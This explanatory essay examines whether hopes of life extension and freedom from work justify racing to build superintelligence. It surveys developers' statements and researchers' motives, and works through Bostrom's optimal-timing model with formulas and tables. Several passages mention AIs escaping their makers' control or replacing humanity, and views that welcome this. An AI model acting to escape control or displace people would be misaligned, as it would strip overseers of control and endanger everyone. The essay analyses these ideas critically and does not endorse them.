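# Longer lives and freedom from work as reasons to build superintelligence

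## What AI developers say superintelligence is for

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are openly trying to, and their leaders have said they want it to bring cures for disease, longer lives, and machines productive enough that people no longer have to work for a living. The same leaders say it could go very badly. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described a possible world of "widely-distributed abundance" but also called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". People disagree sharply about whether the possible benefits justify the risk.

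Four developers have shaped this debate more than most. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and chairs it. Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone than superintelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. An AGI could do the job of a competent cancer researcher, while a superintelligence in that job would get results that no team of cancer researchers could.

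In practice, the line between AGI and superintelligence is blurry. Hassabis told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that AGI means a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has" (transcript on Versolexis). His test, as described in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), is to give an AI only the science from before 1901 and see whether it can work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905. A machine that passed would have outdone nearly every physicist who ever lived, so Hassabis's AGI is close to what other people call superintelligence. He now expects AGI within two or three years.

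Amodei dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. His medical forecasts are about AI at this level, which is superintelligence or very close to it.

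Life extension is medicine that slows, stops or reverses ageing so that people live well beyond today's lifespans. A drug that let most people reach 120 would count, but a cure for cancer would not, because someone cured at 70 would go on ageing as before. Healthspan is the number of years a person lives in good health. A woman who develops dementia at 75 and dies at 85 has a lifespan of 85 years and a healthspan of about 75. A treatment that kept her alive with dementia until 95 would lengthen only her lifespan.

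The catastrophe probability, which people in the field often write as p(doom), is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Someone who puts it at 10 percent thinks that if ten worlds launched superintelligence in the same circumstances, everyone would die in about one of them. The estimate depends on those circumstances, so the same person might say 10 percent for a hurried launch next year and 2 percent for a launch fifteen years from now.

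How bad that loss would be depends partly on which of two competing ethical views is right. On a person-affecting view, we should judge an act by what it does to people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who might or might not come to exist also count. If a couple decides against having a child who would have been happy, nobody is harmed on the person-affecting view, but on the impersonal view the world has one good life fewer. Human extinction would kill some eight billion people and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. If those later lives count, almost any delay that makes extinction less likely seems worthwhile. If they don't, the people who would die of old age during the delay matter far more to the decision.

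### Disease and longer life

Curing disease is the hope that the four developers come closest to sharing, and Amodei has described it in the most detail. He guessed in 2024 that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He thought this could prevent Alzheimer's and nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150. After that, he thought, medicine might improve fast enough for most people now alive to "live as long as they want", though he added that there was no guarantee biology would allow it.

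In his 2024 essay, Amodei counted the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. He imagined the whole list coming true 7 to 12 years after the essay, between 2031 and 2036. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", counting from the present. That gives the same window, so the date hasn't slipped, although it is too early for anything to have tested it. The 2026 forecast includes cures but not the lifespan of 150.

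Amodei also has personal reasons. "I feel the urgency personally," he wrote in September. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he added that he began his career as a biologist looking for better treatments, including for diseases that had affected him and his family. He wrote that he moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually do more for medicine than anything else.

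Amodei had told part of this story before, when he was arguing for a smaller slowdown. In August 2025, in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, the businessman John Collison asked him whether the big danger was that regulation would slow AI down and deprive people of its benefits. Amodei answered that he understood the stakes because he had lost relatives to diseases that became curable a few years later, but that he did not want to take idle chances with civilisation either. He suggested accepting 9 percent economic growth instead of 10 as insurance, and said he was "not at all an advocate" of stopping or pausing. In September 2026 he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. By this he meant deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In November he still described a stop or a pause as "both infeasible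 and undesirable". He had come to favour a much greater slowdown while his wish for cures stayed the same, which suggests that the wish alone doesn't determine how fast AI should advance.

DeepMind's founding plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis gave "solve all disease" and building AGI as examples of ambitious goals. He also leads Isomorphic Labs, a company that designs drugs with AI. When he handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August 2026, he told staff that "the No.1 application of AI should be to improve human health" and spoke of helping to "finally cure diseases like cancer". Google published the message in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

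Hassabis's dates are harder to pin down. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reported in February that Hassabis expected a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, with AI curing major diseases. In June, Nickson (2026), in *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything*, introduced him as believing that AI will help cure every disease on Earth within a decade. That is an interviewer's summary, so the change from "major" to "every", which is a large one, may not be Hassabis's own. Hassabis told Fortune that a drug takes ten years on average to get from a biological target to the market, and that only about one in ten succeeds. Isomorphic exists to improve on those numbers, but at today's pace a decade is long enough for only one round of drug development. All of these statements are about disease, and none mentions lifespans longer than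 today's.

Altman's health goals lie mostly outside OpenAI's formal plans. CNN titled a May 2026 interview *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026), using "treat", a weaker verb than "cure". The interview also covered Retro Biosciences, a company Altman has funded, which has its own stated healthspan goal of adding ten healthy years to human life. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed OpenAI's three main goals as an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy whose gains people share widely, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They mentioned medicine as one of the fields that technology speeds up, much as electricity did in the twentieth century.

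Musk contradicts himself about longer lives, sometimes within a single answer. At Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he called ageing "a very solvable problem", reasoning that a single clock must synchronise the body's cells because nobody has an old left arm and a young right one. Moments later he said there was "some benefit to death", because a society of people who live for a very long time might get "locked in place". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’*, recalled his earlier complaint that leadership would never change if leaders never died, and his remark that he would "prefer to be dead" than reach 100 with dementia or as a burden. Musk also admitted at Davos that he hadn't put much time into ageing. He predicts life extension without quite wanting it, so his comments offer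 little support for it as a reason to build superintelligence.

### Abundance and freedom from work

Musk is a much better source for the hope of freedom from work than for the hope of longer lives. As Fortune (2026) reported, he predicted in November 2025 that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years. He compared having a job to growing vegetables in the back garden when the shop sells them, which is harder but which some people enjoy. He guessed that money would eventually stop mattering. At Davos he said that economic output would equal the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, and that there would be more robots than people, enough that people would run out of things to ask for. He also argued that necessary work and abundance for everyone cannot coexist, so the end of necessary work is part of what he is promising, not just a side effect.

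Elon Musk has doubts about a future without work. In July 2025, while presenting a new version of xAI's chatbot, he said that the idea of a human economy would come to seem "very quaint", and Fortune (2025) reported that he wondered aloud what purpose people would serve in such a future. In 2024, he asked whether a life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better.

The other three have been less enthusiastic about the end of work. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity," excerpted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), Altman promised "enormous" gains in quality of life from faster science and higher productivity. He also expected "whole classes of jobs going away," according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp*, with better goods for everyone in return. A year later he and Pachocki wrote, "Entirely automating everything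 is not the future we want." They thought it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. These positions are compatible, since whole classes of jobs can vanish while others remain. But the emphasis has changed considerably, and the second statement seems slightly at odds with a plan to automate AI research.

Amodei treats the end of paid work as a problem that AI's success would create. He wrote in 2024 that people would probably still find meaning, mostly in their relationships with each other, and that the economic side worried him more. He expected AI eventually to become so capable and so cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense", and he did not claim to know what should replace it. Hassabis speaks of "radical abundance", but the examples Lichtenberg reported were fusion, solar power, new materials and travel to the stars. The claim that AI leaders want to free everyone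 from work therefore fits Musk, but only loosely fits anyone else.

Musk and Hassabis also want to find out how the universe works, a goal that gets less attention. Musk said in 2023 that the overarching purpose of xAI was "just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023), and the mission is still in the title of SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*. Hassabis told the University of Cambridge that he had always seen AGI as the ultimate tool for understanding the universe and our place in it. This is an attractive reason to build superintelligence at some point but a weak reason to hurry, because we could still study the universe in fifty years, whereas a patient who has motor neurone disease today will have died by then.

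### Three questions that run together

Three questions about a goal such as curing Alzheimer's are easy to confuse: whether the goal is good, whether it justifies the speed and risk of building superintelligence now, and whether it is what really motivates the developers.

Whether a benefit is good, whether it motivates a developer, and whether it justifies building AI quickly are separate questions. Amodei has no doubt that cures are good, but he wants development to go more slowly. Musk doubts that very long lives would be good for society, but he builds AI anyway. A vaccine protects people just as well if the company that developed it only wanted money. Motive does matter when the public has to rely on developers' own estimates of the benefits and dangers, because someone with a strong interest in the answer may bias it without meaning to. But neither a company's desire for profit nor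 its founder's loss of a parent shows whether its argument is right.

### The argument in steps

None of the four has given a complete argument that these hopes mean someone should build superintelligence soon. Such an argument would need premises like the following.

1. Much longer healthy lives, and freedom from having to work, would be very good for the people who got them.
2. Superintelligence, if it went well, would bring these things to most people far sooner than they could get them without it.
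3. Delay is therefore very costly, above all because people die before the cures arrive.
4. The catastrophe probability is low enough, and waiting would lower it slowly enough, that launching soon has a larger expected gain than expected loss.
5. The right way of adding up those gains and losses gives most of the weight to people who are alive now.
6. Developers may impose the risk on everyone, either because people have agreed to it or because the benefits make agreement unnecessary.

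The conclusion is that developers are justified in building superintelligence, and in building it soon.

If long lives are good and superintelligence can deliver them, that is a reason to build it one day, but not necessarily soon. The case for building it soon also depends on the harm from delay and on the claim that waiting adds little safety. A person can share all these hopes and still reject that last claim, as Amodei more or less does. In his November essay he objected to picturing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. If he is right, nobody can determine the probability of catastrophe first and then choose a speed, because the speed affects the probability. He had already written in September that an extra year or two, well spent on safety research, could "greatly reduce the risk".

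Developers also have reasons for building superintelligence that involve neither long life nor leisure. When Amodei explained why he opposes a pause, he put the benefits of AI behind the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. That argument could hold even if nobody cared about living to 150, because it depends on facts about rival governments and companies.

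## Whether longer life and freedom from work actually drive the companies

One explanation of the AI race is that the people running it are afraid to die. On this view, ageing will kill them anyway, so they have little to lose by taking a risk on a machine that might stop it. The blogger Tim Urban described this temptation in a 2015 essay on AI. He wanted everyone to be extremely cautious when he thought about all the future lives at stake, but when he thought about not dying, he began to doubt that humanity's music and art were good enough to justify so much caution. He dreaded that people would "figure out how to cure death right after I die".

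Urban wasn't building AI, though, and nobody has direct evidence that the people building it feel as he did. Those who believe the explanation admit that they are speculating. They say evidence is hard to get because wanting to live forever is embarrassing to admit, so even people who work on ageing say they only want others to be healthier. They may be right, but this makes the idea very hard to refute, because a developer's silence about immortality would support it as much as talking about it would. And if the fear of death is strong enough to drive an industry, it is odd that humanity hasn't made research on ageing a priority.

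The four leaders are also rather young for this motive. Altman and Amodei are in their early forties, Hassabis is 50 and Musk is 55. A man of that age in a rich country has less than a 1 percent chance of dying in any given year, so getting superintelligence a year sooner would do very little to improve his own chance of survival. If hurrying added even one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, a developer of that age who cared only about his own survival should prefer to wait. The selfish argument for hurrying is much stronger for a man of 85. But frightened people don't always weigh the odds, and a developer may be thinking of an elderly parent or may believe that hurrying adds no risk.

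### What researchers say off the record

Better evidence comes from Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist who spends much of her time among people who work in AI. For a personal project, she interviewed researchers from the leading AI companies for an hour each, off the record, about what they thought AI would do to the world. Some were friends, some acquaintances and some strangers. When she asked what advice they would give a 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI, almost all of them said they had no idea.

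Sun described these conversations in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Most people she knew in the industry expected AI to destroy a great many jobs within a few years, and it wasn't unusual for a researcher to think there was about a 10 percent chance that it would kill everybody. So she asked them why they were building it.

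Sun thought the most common answer was hope that AI, if it went well, would end all disease and make people immortal. Goods would become very cheap, and everyone could live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state, and spend their time on friends and family instead of on "demeaning wage labour". She believes this vision inspires a lot of people who work in AI, and that many of them would accept years of disruption to reach it. If she is right, longer life and freedom from work matter more to the staff than one would guess from their employers' public statements.

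Many researchers also told her that someone was going to build superintelligence whatever they did. A worried researcher at Anthropic could reason that if Anthropic dropped out, OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on, so it was better to work there and make the technology safer. But someone who really thought superintelligence was inevitable would expect the cures to arrive without their help, and would need some other reason to take the job.

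One such reason is money. People in the industry talk, half-jokingly, about a "permanent underclass", meaning everyone who owns no part of an AI company by the time machines do all the work and labour stops paying. Sun thinks few of them take the idea literally, but she has met many young workers who looked for a job at an AI company because they were afraid of ending up in that class. A friend of hers, a PhD student in computer science at Berkeley, said that about half of her cohort had decided to finish early and take such jobs. In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, Sun said that most people she speaks to in the industry don't expect "super abundance for everyone", at least at first, but expect wealth and power to go to those who already have them. The end of paid work therefore attracts some people to the companies because they look forward to the leisure, and others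 because they want enough shares to be safe when nobody will pay for their labour.

A few people hoped for a successor to humanity. Sun calls their views "successionist-lite", meaning that they don't mind, or would even prefer, a world in which AIs make most of the decisions. One man at a conference told her that he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about a future where "the monkeys are still running the show". She stressed that this view was much rarer than the others, though some of those who held it were influential. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (Qureshi, 2026) left it out of the main motives because it was rare, and listed optimism for humanity, belief that the technology is inevitable and the wish to secure one's own future.

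Sun's interviews can show that these motives exist but not how common each one is, because she drew partly on her own circle and nobody else can check what people told her. People also like to give flattering reasons, such as curing disease, for what they were going to do anyway. But the researchers had no audience to impress, and they admitted several unflattering things, including wanting the money. A bigger limitation is that researchers don't decide how fast their companies go. Sun answers that so few people can build these systems that their personal beliefs carry unusual weight. That seems right about where talent goes but less obviously right about launch dates.

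### Investments and the courtroom

Spending money on longer life is stronger evidence of wanting it than talking about it. Altman has funded Retro Biosciences, which aims to give people ten more healthy years. According to the philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, he has also signed up with Nectome, a startup that wants to preserve people's brains so that someone can later upload their minds to a computer. If so, he presumably wants far more than ten extra years.

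Altman's interest in Nectome's brain preservation is better evidence of what he wants for himself than of why he builds AI or why OpenAI is in a hurry. Confidence in brain preservation ought to make a person more patient, because a preserved brain could wait a century for superintelligence, while a living 80-year-old could not.

The venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen have put money into life-extension companies, as the Taipei Times (2023) reported. But Thiel's part in DeepMind's early history doesn't fit the theory that people fund AI to avoid dying, though it is only one anecdote. Sun, drawing on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, said that DeepMind was running out of money when Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm, decided to back it. Nosek thought that AGI ought to be possible and would be about the coolest thing anyone could invent. Thiel, despite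 his interest in longevity, thought it was crazy to consider funding a company with no business plan.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed much more about money and control. Musk had helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and had given it money. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of planning to turn it into a business to enrich themselves. His most damaging exhibit was Brockman's private journal. In August or September 2017, Brockman had written, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reported that he also wrote of "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and feared that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

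Brockman testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, and Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he hadn't given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The Information reported that Molo repeatedly brought up the size of the stake to suggest that Brockman was motivated more by greed than by the mission. Brockman replied that his own finances still came second to the mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

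Evidence in the case suggested that Musk, too, wanted control of OpenAI. Local News Matters reported that the founders had discussed, but never carried out, a plan to give him a bare majority of the shares, and Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, 11 percent each. The investor Vinod Khosla said that Musk had wanted to be chief executive, according to Fortune (2026). In an earlier ruling, the judge noted evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. OpenAI and its two leaders denied his claims and called him "a frustrated commercial competitor", according to New India Abroad. They had an interest in saying so, since he was suing them and by then owned a rival company.

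Brockman's journal is better evidence than a mission statement because he wasn't writing it to impress anyone. It shows that money and control were on his mind while OpenAI was still a nonprofit. But Musk's lawyers chose the passages that suited their case, and Brockman could have wanted both a billion dollars and a cure for cancer. Neither side had any reason to look for his views on ageing, so the lack of any mention in the coverage is only weak evidence that he didn't care about it. The verdict didn't settle the question of motive, because the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether his complaint was justified (Fortune, 2026).

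The founders' quarrel over who would own most of the shares reveals more about their motives than the line about a billion dollars. A founder who wanted only cures would not much mind who owned the company, as long as somebody found the cures. These founders minded a great deal, so they must have wanted something else too. It needn't have been money, because someone who thinks AGI is dangerous may want to keep it away from people he doesn't trust.

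### Profit, rivalry and ideology

Competition explains the companies' hurry better than the hope of curing disease does. That hope gives a company a reason to build superintelligence, but not to build it before a competitor does. The reasons to be first are the prospect of profit and power, and fear of what a competitor would do with the technology. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies were partly thinking "If we don't do it, somebody else will" and partly wanted to make "tons of money", according to the record on openparliament.ca. He added that some of them were attracted by the prospect of AI replacing humanity.

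Profit alone doesn't explain everything the companies do. Sun pointed out that Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies, even though it would profit from those sales, because Amodei doesn't want authoritarian governments to have the most advanced AI. That refusal is consistent with his public argument against a pause, which suggests that rivalry with China is a real motive, at least for him.

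The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses superintelligence as a fairy tale, but he thinks some people at the companies are serious about it. He guessed that OpenAI took what he considered negligent risks to do well on a hacking test because its staff saw the test as a step towards superintelligence and thought the "far grander goal" excused the risk. He allowed that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public might also have played a part. In this account, the goal is to create superintelligence itself, which would be just as exciting to someone with no interest in curing diseases such as Alzheimer's.

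Torres attributes the race to build superintelligence to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including death. In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally* (2025), Torres argued that many technology leaders want digital beings to replace humans and regard this as progress. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (November 2026), Torres still described such ideologies as "driving current efforts to build a Digital God".

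Torres separates two versions of the idea. Thiel wants technology to make people immortal but would rather keep his body. Others want to become digital by uploading their minds, or to hand the future to AIs that were never human. Much of the evidence for this second group is quotations and meetings. Google's co-founder Larry Page has called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, who believes the proper aim of AGI is to create a worthy successor to humanity, held a symposium on the subject in a San Francisco mansion. He says researchers from all the top Western AI companies attended.

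The evidence shows that these ideas circulate among influential people, but it is much weaker on whether they cause the race to build superintelligence. Going to a symposium doesn't commit anyone to its theme, and Altman's wish to preserve his own brain, which Torres counts as part of the same movement, is no sign that he wants to get rid of everyone else. Torres's list also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has said he would ultimately accept the sacrifice of humanity if it were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other. Yet he is one of the best-known campaigners for a halt to building superintelligence. If the same ideology can lead one person to build it and another to try to stop it, the ideology can't by itself explain why the companies are in a hurry.

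Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that many influential people at AI companies are total utilitarians, who think the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, no matter who has it. If AIs turn out to be conscious and can feel more pleasure than a human on the same amount of energy, a utilitarian should want most of the world's resources to go to AIs. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers whom Hendrycks criticises, have described a compromise in which humans would keep 0.01 percent of the resources. On this account, longer human lives were never the main reason to build superintelligence, because AIs would benefit most from it.

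Hendrycks relies heavily on personal connections to effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian roots that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In 2016, Amodei shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and also works at the company. These connections suggest that Amodei has heard the arguments, but they are poor evidence that he agrees with them. Hendrycks also cites a guess by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 percent of people working in AI are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally better than us, and about another 5 percent because they think AIs would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks grants that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he worries that they would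 accept some risk of it for the sake of an enormous number of happy AIs.

Even so, utilitarian concern for AI minds seems a poor reason to race a rival to market, though it could explain why someone would eventually let AIs take over. An AI that escaped its makers' control would not necessarily be happy, make other AIs happy, or feel anything at all. Total utilitarians also hold the impersonal view, on which almost any delay is worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely, so a consistent utilitarian at an AI company should be among the people there most willing to wait.

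### A reason that is useful to give

Longer life could still affect the race even if it isn't what drives the people at the top, because they can use it to persuade legislators. An executive who opposes a slowdown because it would let a rival catch up can hardly tell a parliament so. He can say instead that people will die waiting for cures, and he may well be right. Andreessen's 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* made this argument, calling deaths that AI would have prevented, had nobody slowed it down, "a form of murder".

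Cures also appeal to the public more than leisure does. Sun said that better health and scientific advances were among the most popular benefits of AI in polling by David Shor's firm, Blue Rose, while a universal basic income was very unpopular because most Americans want to work. Executives would therefore have good reason to talk about curing disease even if they cared more about something else, so their speeches about it are weak evidence of what they want. The appeal of cures seems to be fading, though, as Sun keeps hearing people ask, "Where is the cancer cure?"

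The audience for talk of cures includes the companies' own staff. Sun argued that an executive who cared little about safety might pretend to care, because good researchers do care and would otherwise work elsewhere. Executives could likewise talk about cures to attract researchers without caring about cures themselves. But the researchers who joined for that reason would sincerely want cures and would be helping to build the models, so that hope can motivate much of a company's work even if its leaders don't share it.

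### When motive matters

People who want AI to go slower also face accusations about their motives. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, the programmer Robert O'Callahan (2026) explained that he signed a petition for slower AI development because he agreed with it, and complained that critics kept accusing people like him of wanting to shut out competitors or advertise their products. He knew some of the other signatories and thought they were sincere. He then guessed at the critics' hidden motives too, suggesting that they were partly just afraid.

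In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked whether company leaders had given the same warnings about AI before they had companies, and whether experts with no stake in those companies agreed with them. He answered yes to both. The first question also helps to judge whether leaders sincerely hope that AI will bring cures. When DeepMind adopted its plan to solve everything with AI, it had no product and refused to commercialise, by Sun's account. That counts in favour of Hassabis's sincerity. Amodei's account of moving into AI for the sake of medicine dates from 2026, so it is weaker evidence. Sincerity at the start also doesn't guarantee sincerity later. Brockman wrote about making his first billion dollars when OpenAI was less than two years old.

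A developer's selfish motive is a reason to check any part of its argument that depends on the developer's word, though the motive doesn't make the argument wrong. Anyone can look up some of the facts, such as how many people die of heart disease, but very few people outside a company can find out how its unreleased models behave or what safety work it skipped to meet a deadline. For that information, the public relies on people who gain from a launch.

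A company's motives also help to predict what it will do when its goals conflict. At the moment, curing disease, making money and beating rivals all call for better AI, so it is hard to tell from the outside which a developer cares about most. That would change if another year of safety work made the cures more likely but let a competitor launch first. A developer that mainly wanted the cures would take the year, unless it thought the competitor's version would be too dangerous, while one that mainly wanted to win would launch. A government can't tell in advance which kind of developer it is dealing with, so it would be unwise to rely on developers to delay voluntarily.

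## The life-expectancy argument for building soon

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) made a much fuller case for hurrying than any of the four developers has offered. He asked when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, assuming they want long and good lives. He took the person-affecting view, so people who might never exist don't count. On many assumptions his answer was fairly soon, even if building it carried a substantial risk of killing everybody.

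### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks critics are wrong to compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with the whole human race, as they often do. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette avoids the danger, he argues, but everyone already faces death from ordinary causes. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes enormously.

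He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation might kill the patient, but without it the patient runs a small risk of a fatal heart attack each day, and those risks add up. If surgeons are getting better at the operation, it may make sense to wait, but not so long that the disease kills the patient first.

The analogy makes the decision feel more urgent than it is under Bostrom's own estimates. The patient expects to live only a few more months, whereas Bostrom estimates that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. A closer match would be a healthy woman of 33 who knows she will die at about 73 without the operation and can have it whenever she likes. She has a good reason to have it eventually, but she can wait while the surgeons practise.

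In Bostrom's first model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. If nobody launches it, people live another 40 years on average. He supposes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 1 in 1,400, and people who face it every year will live another 1,400 years on average. They would still die, but from causes such as accidents rather than old age.

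Let $x$ be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97.1\%.$$

If building superintelligence had a 97 percent chance of killing everyone at once and a 3 percent chance of letting people live for 1,400 years, they would live for 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 they would have had without it.

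The threshold is much lower if AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, which might happen if it cured many diseases but did little about ageing. People would then have 60 years left instead of 40, and launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below a third. Amodei's hope of a 150-year lifespan gives a threshold in between, at about 67 percent, because a person in their early thirties would have nearly 120 years left.

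### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching, so Bostrom next asks how long people should wait while researchers make the technology safer. He assumes that until launch each person has a constant yearly death rate $m_0 = 1/40$, and that after a successful launch this drops to $m_1 = 1/1400$. A launch today would kill everyone with probability $p_0$, and safety work cuts that probability by a fraction $g$ every year. After $t$ years the risk is

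$$P(t)=p_0e^{-rt}, \qquad r=-\ln(1-g).$$

If $g$ is 10 percent, $r$ is about 0.105, and a risk of 50 percent falls to 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. The number of years that a person now alive can expect to live, if the launch happens at time $t$, is

$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that the person is still alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years.

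To find the best launch date, differentiate $E(t)$ and set the result to zero. After cancelling common factors, this leaves

$$rP = m_0(1-P)-m_1.$$

The left side is what a little more waiting gains, because the risk of catastrophe falls. The right side is what it costs. Some people die who would have had a probability of $1-P$ of reaching the long life, and the small term $m_1$ is an allowance for the ordinary life that everyone enjoys in the meantime. Solving for $P$ gives the risk at which to launch, and putting $P=p_0e^{-rt}$ gives the date:

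$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}, \qquad t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left[\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right].$$

If the risk is already below $P^*$, the formula for $t^*$ gives a negative number and the best choice is to launch immediately.

The starting risk $p_0$ doesn't appear in the formula for $P^*$. An optimist who puts today's risk at 20 percent and a pessimist who puts it at 95 percent should therefore launch at the same level of risk, as long as they agree about how fast safety improves. The pessimist has to wait longer to reach that level.

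Suppose safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year. Then $P^*$ is $0.0243/0.1304$, or about 19 percent. Someone who starts with a 50 percent risk should wait about 9.4 years, and someone who starts with a 20 percent risk should wait about 0.7 years. With a starting risk of 50 percent, life expectancy is 700 years if the launch is immediate, about 910 after a 9.4-year wait, and about 813 after a 20-year wait. The table gives the best waits for other rates of progress.

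| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
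| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years instead of 31.4 for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year. This looks like a slip, since it repeats the neighbouring figure and doesn't fit the formula.)

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If safety improves very fast, a short wait removes nearly all of the danger. If it hardly improves at all, people die while they wait and get almost nothing in return, so under the formula, the best choice at a 50 percent risk and progress of 1 percent a year is to launch immediately. The best wait is longest at rates in between, but for someone who starts at a 50 percent risk, it is never longer than about 9.6 years.

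A planner who repeated the calculation every year would keep getting the same launch date, because the risk would be lower each time while the target $P^*$ stayed the same.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

The calculations so far give a year of life in the thirty-first century the same weight as next year. Bostrom then adds a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a decision-maker gives less weight to later benefits. This rate reflects only impatience, since the model accounts separately for the chance of dying first. He next assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and finally that each additional year of life is worth slightly less than the one before. The rows of this table add these changes one at a time, and the last two columns show the results if the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

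| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking now rather than never | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 21% | 8.4 years |

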